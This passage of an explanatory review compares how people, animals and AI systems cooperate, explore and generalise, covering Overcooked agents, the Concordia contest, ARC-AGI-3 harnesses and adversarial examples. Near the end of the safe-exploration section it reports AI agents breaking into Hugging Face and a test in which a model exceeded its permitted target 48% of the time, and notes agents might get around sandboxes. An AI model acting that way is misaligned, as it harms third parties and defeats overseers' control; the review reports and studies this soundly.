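The human model behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, so it may also have succeeded by exposing the agent trained with it to a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but later work made it more plausible.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used a method called fictitious co-play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each could settle on its own conventions. They saved three versions of each agent (untrained, half-trained and fully trained), then trained a new agent with all 96 versions as partners. The partners had stopped learning, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

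In a study with 114 people, the new agent scored higher than one trained with a model of human play, and people strongly preferred it as a partner. But the comparison wasn't a fair test of how useful human data is, because that model was based on only a few recorded games, so the other agent had seen much less varied play.

Differences in the partners' skill mattered a great deal. When Strouse and colleagues left the untrained and half-trained versions out of training, the agent delivered 4.7 soups per game with a simulated human, down from 10.6, and 1.0 with a partner that acted at random, down from 8.6. An agent trained only with experts had apparently not learned to do the work that a weak partner leaves undone.

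All 96 partners were still trained with the same reward, for delivering soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup, although this takes many extra moves. An agent trained by fictitious co-play has trained only with partners that make onion soup in this kitchen, and it spoils the person's plan. A helpful agent would have to notice what its partner wants as well as how well its partner plays.

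People also follow more than one convention. In a study with 25 people in Coordination Ring, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that the convention an agent learns from pure self-play worked well in only half of situations where the choice of convention mattered. Only an agent trained to handle several conventions beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner, and the result was barely statistically significant.

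### New partners in new kitchens

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked. Almost all test agents with new partners but in the same kitchen where they trained. Zhang and colleagues varied both the partner and the kitchen. They trained a pool of partners in many computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with that pool, again in many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later. To do this well, it had to anticipate its partner's next move.

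The method's first test was a simpler task, in which two agents must meet at one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with the goals in fixed places failed when the goals moved. An agent trained on many arrangements, but only with copies of itself, coped with new arrangements. When the partner was also new, it scored about half as much as the agent trained with varied arrangements and partners.

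In Overcooked, 73 people played a short game with each of six agents, and the new agent again scored highest. It had never trained in the kitchens used for this test, while four of the other five agents had. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

The agent seems to adjust to its partner's skill. In one situation, the agent was carrying an onion and could either put it in the nearest pot or use it to complete the soup in another pot. With a well-trained partner, it usually chose the nearest pot, since it could rely on the partner to bring more onions, but with a poorly trained partner it preferred to complete the soup so that the team would have at least one soup to deliver.

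This is good evidence that an agent can learn to handle both new partners and new places at once, without a copy of any human brain mechanism. But only the layout of the kitchens changed, not the rules or the task, and each agent had practised for three billion steps.

### When interests conflict

Both cooks in Overcooked get the same reward, so neither gains by refusing to help. Success in the game therefore doesn't show how an agent would treat a partner whose interests differed from its own. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018) presents an algorithm, S#, designed to cooperate with such partners.

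S# first generates a set of possible strategies from the rules of a game. It estimates how much each could earn and sets aside those that fall short of a target payoff. Among the rest, it gives priority to strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. It follows one for several rounds, adjusts the target based on the payoff it received, and selects again. Each strategy corresponds to a plan that a person can understand, so S# can announce its plan using messages from a fixed list.

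In the main study, 66 people played three repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, without being told whether their partner was a person. In some games, the players could send messages. Sending a message didn't reduce a player's payoff, and players didn't have to keep their promises, but messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the machine player, S#. With messages, people and S# cooperated about as well as two people did, and many players couldn't tell that S# was a machine.

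Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did. S# rarely broke off cooperation once it was established and usually did what it had said it would do, while many people broke off cooperation or failed to keep their word. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, they would have cooperated nearly as much as its copies did.

S# did this without human drives or a detailed model of its partner's mind. However, it sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and less praise. Dafoe and colleagues warn that the same abilities serve both cooperation and coercion, and that warning applies to S#.

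Hiding the partner's identity may also have helped. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) notes that people cooperate less with machines in games played for real rewards. S# also received a full description of each game and its payoffs before the first round, an advantage that agents seldom have outside a laboratory.

### Separating the setting from the company

An agent that does well in an unfamiliar setting may just have had easy partners. Melting Pot, a set of tests that Joel Leibo and others published in 2021 for agents trained by reinforcement learning, addresses this problem by separating the setting and its rules (the substrate) from the other agents in it (the background population).

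In the Harvest game described earlier, for example, the substrate includes the orchard, how fast apples grow back, and the power to fine other players. Researchers can keep the substrate and replace restrained players with greedy ones, or keep the players and change the orchard. If an agent's score drops only when the other players change, its success depended on the original players.

Smith and colleagues used this separation to test language models, placing each agent in two kinds of group. In visitor mode, the tested agent is in the minority and has to notice what the others do and fit in with it. Resident mode makes copies of the agent the majority and tests whether they keep cooperating when a few outsiders join. An agent that always cooperates might fit in well as a visitor among other cooperators, but outsiders could easily exploit it when it is a resident.

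### The Concordia contest

Smith and colleagues used this design in a 2024 contest and published the results in December 2025. Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same language model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, so the teams competed only on the software around it, such as memory and prompts. A program called the game master described each scene in words and decided what happened when an agent acted.

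The contest had five settings. Before it began, the organisers tagged each setting with the abilities they thought it required.

| Setting | What the agents do | Abilities required |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Talk, then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, following conventions |
| Pub | Agree with friends on where to go, though some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, handling hidden information, social networks |
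| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Strike | Decide each day whether to strike for better pay or go to work | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| Two villages | Negotiate an alliance against raiders and keep their own villagers on side | Negotiation, persuasion |

Teams could practise on public scenarios for two months. The organisers then tested the finished agents in 14 scenarios the teams had not seen. These changed the time, the place, the number of players and their behaviour. The organisers also included some uncooperative new companions to check whether the agents could avoid being exploited.

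To compare scenarios, Smith and colleagues rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest possible and 1 the highest. The average was 0.43. The agents averaged almost 0.9 in one scenario but scored below 0.5 in most.

They ranked the agents by Elo rating, a system also used in chess, in which a player gains more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. The leading agent scored 1588, and a simple comparison agent supplied by the organisers scored 1477. On the usual chess scale, that gap means the leader would beat the comparison agent about 65% of the time. Ten of the 25 entries ranked below the comparison agent, and only five scored significantly higher.

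The top five entries and the comparison agent then played one another. MegaMind, which had led the first round, chose among several "personalities" to counter the agents it faced. It had the lowest Elo rating of the six in the final, although other scoring methods ranked it fourth. An agent that had come fourth in the first round won by every method. It looked for common ground with the others while also considering its own expected profit. Ratings based on so few players are noisy, but the change in order suggests that an agent that scores well with one set of partners may not do so with another.

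Two teams designed agents to recognise their own copies, which could help in resident mode. These agents finished 20th and 23rd in a ranking of 26 that included the comparison agent. Like the Hanabi players, they relied on partners that shared their code.

### Why persuasion and enforcement were hard

Five requirements each reduced an average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the comparison agent mainly in their skill at persuasion. The lowest-scoring agents were notably weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

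Smith and colleagues don't identify a specific cause, but the failures they describe suggest that agents may have struggled to persuade others and enforce norms because they easily lost track of what they were doing. Agents got distracted, made selfish choices or lost track of their goals, and contestants found that an agent's actions often didn't match its words. In the strike setting, for example, a worker who urges everyone to strike and then goes to work will have trouble persuading them the next day. To enforce a norm, an agent also has to notice that someone has broken it, remember who it was, and respond in a way that changes that player's behaviour.

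The tags are too coarse to confirm this explanation. Every setting except haggling requires persuasion, so low scores for persuasion could reflect anything that makes haggling easier than the other four. Only the reality show and the strike require agents to discourage antisocial behaviour, and both also require persuasion.

Several teams reported that their agents did much better in practice than in the final test. They may have tuned the agents to the practice scenarios, much as the self-play cooks became tuned to their own copies. But contestants also said that the organisers changed the model used for evaluation partway through, which could explain some of the drop.

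The contest is more useful for learning how to measure cooperation than for judging what current systems can do. It tested one fairly small model from 2024, which sometimes failed to produce a relevant reply. A newer model might persuade others far better and still be a poor partner, so researchers would have to repeat the tests on newer models.

### Teams of agents at work

In a more recent experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested whether the way language models behave in games predicts how well they work together. They had 41 openly available models play six economic games, then put each model to work in teams on scientific reports. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence, analysing data, building statistical models and writing up the results. The agents shared one budget, so one that wrote at length left less money for the others. The researchers generated the data themselves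 and knew the right answers, and another language model judged the reports.

The best predictor was how much a model took in a game where agents use resources from a common pool to improve their own part of a joint product. One bad part can ruin the product, but whatever an agent takes leaves less for everyone else. For each standard deviation more that a model took, the completeness of the reports it wrote was lower by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, their quality by 0.16 and their accuracy by 0.02.

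Other games gave more mixed results. In one, each of ten players chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own. If everyone chooses 10, each earns 10, but if one player chooses 0, anyone who chose 10 loses 10. Models that chose higher efforts wrote more accurate but less complete reports. Models that gave more to their group in a public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports, although the judge rated their quality higher. So a model that is generous in a game isn't reliably good at working with others.

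Kumar and colleagues controlled for each model's size and its scores on tests of general ability, but the 41 models still differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that cooperative habits caused the better reports. Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence because the model stays the same. When the researchers prompted agents to think about what the others believed and intended, they made choices in the games that were better for everyone. In the science task, the same kind of prompt made the reports slightly more complete but no more accurate.

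The games may still help developers rule out the worst candidates, since all six together took about a minute and a half to run, compared with more than ten minutes for one science project. But each project used copies of a single model, so a model that passed might still work badly with people or with other models, as the self-play cooks did.

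## How fast do people, animals and machines learn in new environments?

Zhang and colleagues' cooking agent needed three billion steps of practice before it could work with a stranger in an unfamiliar kitchen. The people it cooked with played one short game with each agent. Comparing these amounts of practice makes the agent look extremely slow to learn, partly because the comparison leaves out nearly everything the people had learned before the game.

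### What counts as experience

If a game lasted five minutes and each second of a person's time counts as one step, the person had 300 steps with the agent and the machine needed 3 billion, ten million times as many. But a 30-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has also had about 630 million seconds of practice at seeing, reaching for things and not bumping into people. If those seconds count, the machine needed less than five times as many steps as the person, and if evolution counts as well, the person may have needed more steps than the machine.

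Which figure to use depends on the question. Only the time in the factory matters for estimating how long a robot will take to adapt to it. Judging whether brains have a better method of learning than machines also requires counting what each learner started with, including evolution for the person and pretraining for the machine.

Comparisons of learning speed also depend on the unit used to measure experience. Hours are a poor measure for a program, which can play years of games in a day if it runs on enough computers. Counting actions avoids that problem but leaves out what a learner picks up by watching. Words are the obvious unit for a language model's pretraining, but a child learns a lot without words, for example about floors and falling.

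### Mice in a labyrinth

Some animals learn very quickly by at least one of these measures. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, let mice roam a complex labyrinth with a reward in one place. After ten rewards, the mice were making correct ten-bit choices, each equivalent to ten yes-or-no decisions in a row. Guessing would get such a choice right about once in 1,024 tries. Mice learn about a thousand times more slowly in the standard laboratory task, where an animal repeatedly picks one of two options. Many of the mice in the labyrinth also improved abruptly from one minute to the next, as if they had just understood the layout.

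A mouse in the labyrinth makes about 2,000 decisions an hour. If it takes an hour to collect ten rewards, it has had ten experiences counting by rewards, or about 2,000 counting by decisions.

The larger count may be closer to the truth, because mice seem to learn a lot without any reward. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) tested mice in a reconfigurable three-dimensional labyrinth. The mice learned a complex route within a few rewards and then coped with similar problems. Computer modelling suggested that much of the learning happened before the first reward, while each mouse was building a model of its surroundings. This fits Sutton's view that reward is only a small part of what an agent learns from.

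Zheng and colleagues also tested mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, the regions that scientists usually credit with fast learning and memory. These mice could do everything the other mice could, and remembered the task for weeks. They were slower to get started, mainly because they explored less efficiently. The result makes it unclear which parts of the brain to copy. A simulation of the whole mouse cortex, which Mineault and colleagues propose as one project, could miss much of what makes a mouse good at mazes. But the study is a new preprint, and other regions may have taken over while the mutant mice were growing up.

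In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, 14 mice learned another maze more slowly, taking 3 to 18 days to settle on the best route. Those that explored more at the start tended to learn sooner.

Animal experiments can also include pretraining. The eight mice in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* learned what the reward signal meant in a small maze before they moved to a larger one, where they faced four layouts in turn. They completed more trials per session as they gained experience in the first three layouts, and completed trials at a high rate from the start in the fourth. Someone who saw only the fourth layout would probably overestimate how quickly mice learn without prior experience.

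### The same game for people and programs

Video games let researchers give people and programs the same unfamiliar task. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) compared human players with several learning programs on new games. The paper's own program, EMPA, starts with ideas that psychologists find in infants, such as that the world contains solid objects and that some things move in pursuit of goals. It uses these ideas to guess the rules of a game, and chooses actions that will show which guesses are right.

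Suppose the player touches a blue square and the square vanishes. EMPA raises the probability of the rules that predicted this, lowers the probability of the others, and plans its next moves using the most likely rules. EMPA learned new games in minutes of play, about as efficiently as people did.

This supports the idea that people learn quickly because of what they already know. Sutskever thinks people also have a better method of learning. EMPA's success doesn't rule that out, because its designers chose both its starting knowledge and its method to suit this kind of game. The work of designing EMPA is also a form of experience, though nobody can say how many steps it was equivalent to.

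Differences between bodies can also spoil a comparison, as in the example of the short-sighted baby and the robot. In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy and colleagues (2020) avoided this by letting children and programs steer the same figure through the same virtual maze. The figure could only go forward or back and turn left or right. The researchers planned to test 50 children aged four and five. Children who explored more without being prompted in the first part of the game found the goal more easily in the next.

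The children and programs had the same maze and controls, but the researchers still had to decide which moments to compare. Both keep walking when they are in a long corridor, so a measure that includes every step makes them look more alike than they are. The paper describes work in progress, which so far has shown more about how children explore than about whether they explore better than machines.

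### Games without instructions

The best-known test of how current AI systems explore is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player might have to find out which shape it controls, what happens when that shape touches another, and what completes the level.

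The games in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on the same sort of infant knowledge that EMPA starts with. Each game has several levels, which get harder as the player has to combine what it learned earlier. Apart from some easy opening levels, a player choosing at random should solve a level less than once in 10,000 tries.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 hidden to test companies' models and another 55 hidden for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly have different rules, so that practising on the public games gives developers less of an advantage.

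The score depends on how many actions the AI takes. For each level that it completes, the score is

S = (h / a)²

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 100, it scores 1%. It can earn up to 115% on a level by beating the baseline. Only moves in the game count, so the AI can think for as long as it likes between them.

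Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. An AI that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. One that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. The total score is the average across all games. Testers stop the AI on any level where it has used five times as many actions as people typically need; by then, it could earn at most 4% for that level.

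This scoring gives almost no credit for blind searching. In a 2025 preview of the test, an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The preview's winner trained a network to predict which actions would change the picture, and used it to try as many useful-looking moves as possible.

### How good are the people?

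The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people completed every level of each game on their first attempt. It tested each game on about ten members of the public in San Francisco and rejected games that didn't meet this standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the public games. All ten people who played one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another. Altogether, people solved a game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

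The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by only the people who completed it. It used to be the number taken by the second-best player. ARC Prize relaxed the baseline partly because luck on one early move could put a level's best score out of reach, however well someone played afterwards.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. An AI that scored 100% would therefore be well ahead of an ordinary player.

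### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, the best AI score on the hidden games was 0.50%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of connecting a model to the game. The standard harness gives every company's models the same simple connection, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, these features keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the record when it gets too long.

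OpenAI had already found that this matters a lot with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at that time threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, enough for at most about 42 full grids. The model could see some of its recent moves and brief notes about them, but it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

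François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, considers settings like these fair if the developer didn't make them for the test and offers them to all its customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses built to solve ARC-AGI-3. One such harness, whose programmers had done some of the exploring themselves, raised an older Claude model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

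*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of almost 99% on the public games, a figure that ARC Prize hasn't verified. The harness has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against past moves, and use it to plan. This method resembles EMPA's, and it may well be a good general way to explore. But this result also has the difficulty that the public games are easier and a designer can study them beforehand.

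Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden games using general-purpose memory features, so this result is much better evidence. Many news reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerated the improvement, because Sol had used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this mistake, which TNW had also made. On the standard harness, the record rose from 7.8% to 30.2% with Opus 5 and then to 62.7% with Astra. Memory can't fully explain the 99.9%, since Sol had similar features when it scored 38.3% on the easier games.

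The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for testing whether a machine can explore, because it lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as the human players could. With it, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions even after machines could solve the games. Machines can now explore an unfamiliar environment efficiently, at least if the environment is a small game with fixed rules.

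Some of the early failures may have had causes other than poor exploration. *DiG-bench* (2026) adapted the ideas of five public ARC-AGI-3 games into games made of short strings of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the hidden games in March, completed every level of all five, and people no longer finished in fewer steps than the model did. However, some of the original puzzles depend on spatial features that text can't reproduce, so the text versions may simply have been easier.

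### How new were the games?

A model may also have practised on something similar to the test. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some evidence that this helped. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks training on similar games would produce this pattern, though his test can't show whether Anthropic trained Opus 5 that way.

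The foundation believes something like this had already happened with its previous tests, which were puzzles on coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code for the colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code. Astra also came out after ARC-AGI-3. Counting moves from the start of a game leaves out any such practice, as well as the years many human players have spent on video games.

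Astra compares well with people on the number of actions it takes, but not on cost. At the setting where it took half as many actions, running Astra on the 55 hidden games cost $17,332, or about $315 each. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus if they solved it, so Astra cost roughly 25 times as much before bonuses. ARC Prize also estimates that a player's brain uses 0.067 cents' worth of energy per game. Astra's price is about 470,000 times that, though the comparison is unfair because the price covers much more than electricity.

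The result still bears on the argument that machines don't learn the way animals do. Sutton complains that a language model doesn't change when something unexpected happens. Astra's weights presumably stayed the same while it played, but it changed its notes. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, what they did and which moves to make next, and it revised its plans as it went. That was enough for these games, but most of them take a person only a few minutes, so they can't show whether a machine could keep learning like this for years.

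### Learning without getting hurt

The foundation argues that its score covers risk as well as speed, because a player that takes fewer actions meets fewer hazards. But one reckless action can do more damage than a hundred careful ones. In ARC-AGI-3, a player that loses can restart the level. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), the restart counts as an action, so walking into a trap to see what it does only lowers the player's efficiency slightly. That may be a sensible experiment in a puzzle game, but a robot on a staircase needs another way to learn about hazards.

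The rule described earlier forbids dangerous states at every step, even during training. A looser rule has the agent earn as much reward as it can while keeping the harm it expects to do below a limit:

maximise J(π) subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

J(π) is the expected reward, as before. The function *c* measures how much harm each action does, and *d* is the limit the designers set on the expected total harm over time.

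A limit on average harm can permit rare disasters. Suppose a kitchen robot's expected harm is limited to 0.5 per day, with a broken plate counting as 1 and a badly burned person as 1,000. A policy that breaks a plate every day exceeds the limit, but one that badly burns somebody once in 10,000 days is allowed, because its expected harm is only 0.1 per day. The designers could make burns count for more or use the stricter rule, but either way they have to think of burns in advance.

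A common method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for each unit of harm, and raises the penalty for as long as the harm exceeds the limit. If the penalty starts low, the agent has to do some damage before it learns to be careful, but if it starts high, the agent may barely explore, the overcautious behaviour that Mani and colleagues warn about.

In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice learned the shortest route to a shelter while exploring a new arena, before they had met any threat. They had to learn the layout, but their preference for short escape routes was innate. Engineers could similarly make an agent find a way back to safety before it explores further. They would still have to define safety for the agent, which evolution has largely done for mice.

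Play lets young animals practise with less at stake. A puppy that loses a play fight can try again, as a player can in ARC-AGI-3. The closest equivalent for a robot is a simulator, where it can fall repeatedly without damage. But puppies play in the physical world, whereas a simulator is useful only to the extent that it resembles that world. Javed makes this criticism of simulators for self-driving cars.

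Parents change the environment as well as the learner, which the formula leaves out. A toddler behind a stair gate can crawl wherever she likes without understanding stairs. Developers do much the same when they run an agent on an isolated computer or have someone approve its riskier actions. This works as long as the adult can foresee dangers better than the child, but it may stop working if an agent finds ways around these safeguards that its developers hadn't thought of.

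As with learning speed, whether animals explore safely depends on what one counts. A mouse that runs from the first predator it meets has inherited a response that evolved because predators killed many other mice. A toddler stays safe largely because somebody is watching her. Mineault and colleagues are right that people usually explore without disaster, but a machine that copied only the child's way of learning would lack much of what keeps the child safe.

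There is little evidence on machines, because none of the comparisons between people and programs in new games measured harm. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a relevant test, which OpenAI designed after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra never did. But OpenAI was testing its own model, and the test concerns a boundary that people had set beforehand, whereas an agent exploring somewhere new also has to recognise dangers that nobody has told it about.

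## Do skills survive unfamiliar inputs?

An agent exploring somewhere new can avoid a hazard only if it recognises the hazard, which may not look like anything in its training data. A familiar object may look different, as when fog blurs a staircase, or familiar objects may appear in a new combination, such as a ladder laid across a garden pond. Researchers have compared people and machines on both kinds of change.

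### Patterns that people don't see

Some of the hardest pictures for a network to classify are adversarial examples, which somebody has altered on purpose, such as the chihuahua that was labelled a "microwave". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) developed the explanation mentioned earlier, that networks rely on features that a small change can spoil.

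They define a feature as any function *f* that gives a picture *x* a number, such as how furry it looks. Suppose a network has to tell dogs (*y* = +1) from cats (*y* = −1). A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the most damaging change δ from a permitted set, such as changes too small for a person to notice:

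E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

For example, the shape of the ears might score 0.6 on the first measure and a faint pattern in the fur 0.8. An attacker can't change the ears much without anyone noticing, so their score falls only to 0.5. But the attacker can reverse the fur pattern, which lowers its score to −0.8. A network with ordinary training will use both features.

To test whether such faint patterns carry information, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs in ten categories and altered each one very slightly, until a trained network put it in a wrong category. They then labelled the photograph with that category. To a person, the set looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

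When the researchers picked the wrong labels at random, the new network got 63.3% of the test photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. In a stricter version, each category always got the same wrong label, so a network that went by what people can see would call every dog a cat. The network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something true about dogs from patterns that people don't notice.

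In the reverse experiment, the researchers altered the photographs to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network given ordinary training on these photographs was much harder to fool.

On this account, a network that misclassifies an adversarial example has done what it was trained to do, and its training did not require it to see as people do. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that designers who want robust networks will have to build human preferences about features into the training. That supports copying people, though it doesn't require copying neurons.

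The account is incomplete. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular network and use no general feature of the data, which Ilyas and colleagues had allowed was possible. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are as useful as they seem. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are small parts of things people do look at, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, machine vision is less alien than the experiment with the wrong labels suggests.

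### Noise, blur and rotation

Images are distorted by rain or a dirty lens more often than by deliberate attacks. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three well-known networks on photographs with twelve kinds of distortion, including noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a flash of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or truck. The short exposure gave the brain little time for more than a single pass of processing, which is all these networks do.

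People and networks recognised objects in images about equally well when only the colours changed. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better with blur, rotation and uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The networks also made odd errors, such as one network answering "bottle" to almost everything when the uniform noise was strong.

Training on distorted pictures solved the problem only for the distortions used in training. A network trained on one distortion did far better on it than people did. To a person, uniform noise looks much like salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, but a network trained on either scored close to chance on the other. Even networks trained on eight kinds of picture, including one of these noises, scored only 11–14% on the other. Guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained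 on that noise scored over 70%.

Engineers can't train a network on every possible distortion, but people don't seem to need such training. Geirhos and colleagues point out that someone at a carnival can recognise objects through a shower of confetti even if they have never been in one before.

Three years later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models now beat people on 12 of the sets, but people were still ahead on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a bottle covered in bear fur.

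| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, more data | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

More training data made the biggest difference to accuracy. In the first two rows of the table, the same design scored almost 12 percentage points higher when trained on far more pictures, although the training method also differed. Some of the progress may be less impressive than it looks, because a huge collection of web pictures probably includes some grey or low-contrast ones, which would make parts of the test familiar. The people might also have done better if they had seen each picture for longer than a fifth of a second.

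Protecting a network against attackers did not make it robust in general. The more adversarial training a network had received, the worse it coped with random distortions. Turning a picture on its side cut accuracy by half.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

The last column of the table measures whether a model and a person fail on the same pictures. If *o* is the share of pictures on which they are both right or both wrong, and *e* is the share expected by chance given their accuracy, error consistency is

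κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose a person and a network each recognise 80 pictures out of 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on about 64 and both wrong on about 4, so *e* is 0.68. If they fail on the same 20 pictures, they agree on all 100 and κ is 1. If they have only 10 failures in common, they agree on 80 pictures and κ is 0.375.

No model in the table reaches even that. Noisy Student, the most accurate, makes mistakes that are less humanlike than the plain ResNet-50's. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with their captions, comes closest to people, but Geirhos and colleagues couldn't trace this to its data, training method or design alone. The more accurate models' mistakes were more humanlike on the five sets where people were ahead, but not on the other twelve.

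The networks resembled one another much more. On sketches, two networks of different design trained on the same pictures had an error consistency of 0.74. A network with one of these designs, trained instead on pictures repainted in the styles of various artists, had a consistency of only 0.44 with the original version. The training pictures seemed to affect a network's mistakes more than its design did.

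This matters for anyone who supervises a machine. A driver supervising a self-driving car has to guess when it will misread the road, which is hard if the car fails where she would not. But because she makes different mistakes, she can catch some of the car's, whereas a second network trained on the same data might well miss them too.

A badly chosen test can also create a difference between people and machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs bit by bit until most people could no longer recognise them. The last small step cut people's success by 71 percentage points and the machine's by 14, so the researchers concluded that people use features that machines don't. But they had chosen the pictures at the point where people fail. When other researchers chose crops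 at the point where a machine failed, the machine's success dropped more than people's.

### New combinations of known parts

A child who learns to skip can immediately understand "skip backwards". This ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack it and so can't be good models of the mind.

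An invented language is a good test because nobody can have met it before. Suppose that words stand for coloured circles or for things to do with them, and you see four examples:

| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| mip | red |
| dov | blue |
| mip zan | red, red, red |
| mip gur dov | blue, red |

You can probably work out that "zan" means three times and that "gur" swaps what is on either side of it. So "dov zan" means three blues, and "dov zan gur mip" means one red followed by three blues, although no example was that long.

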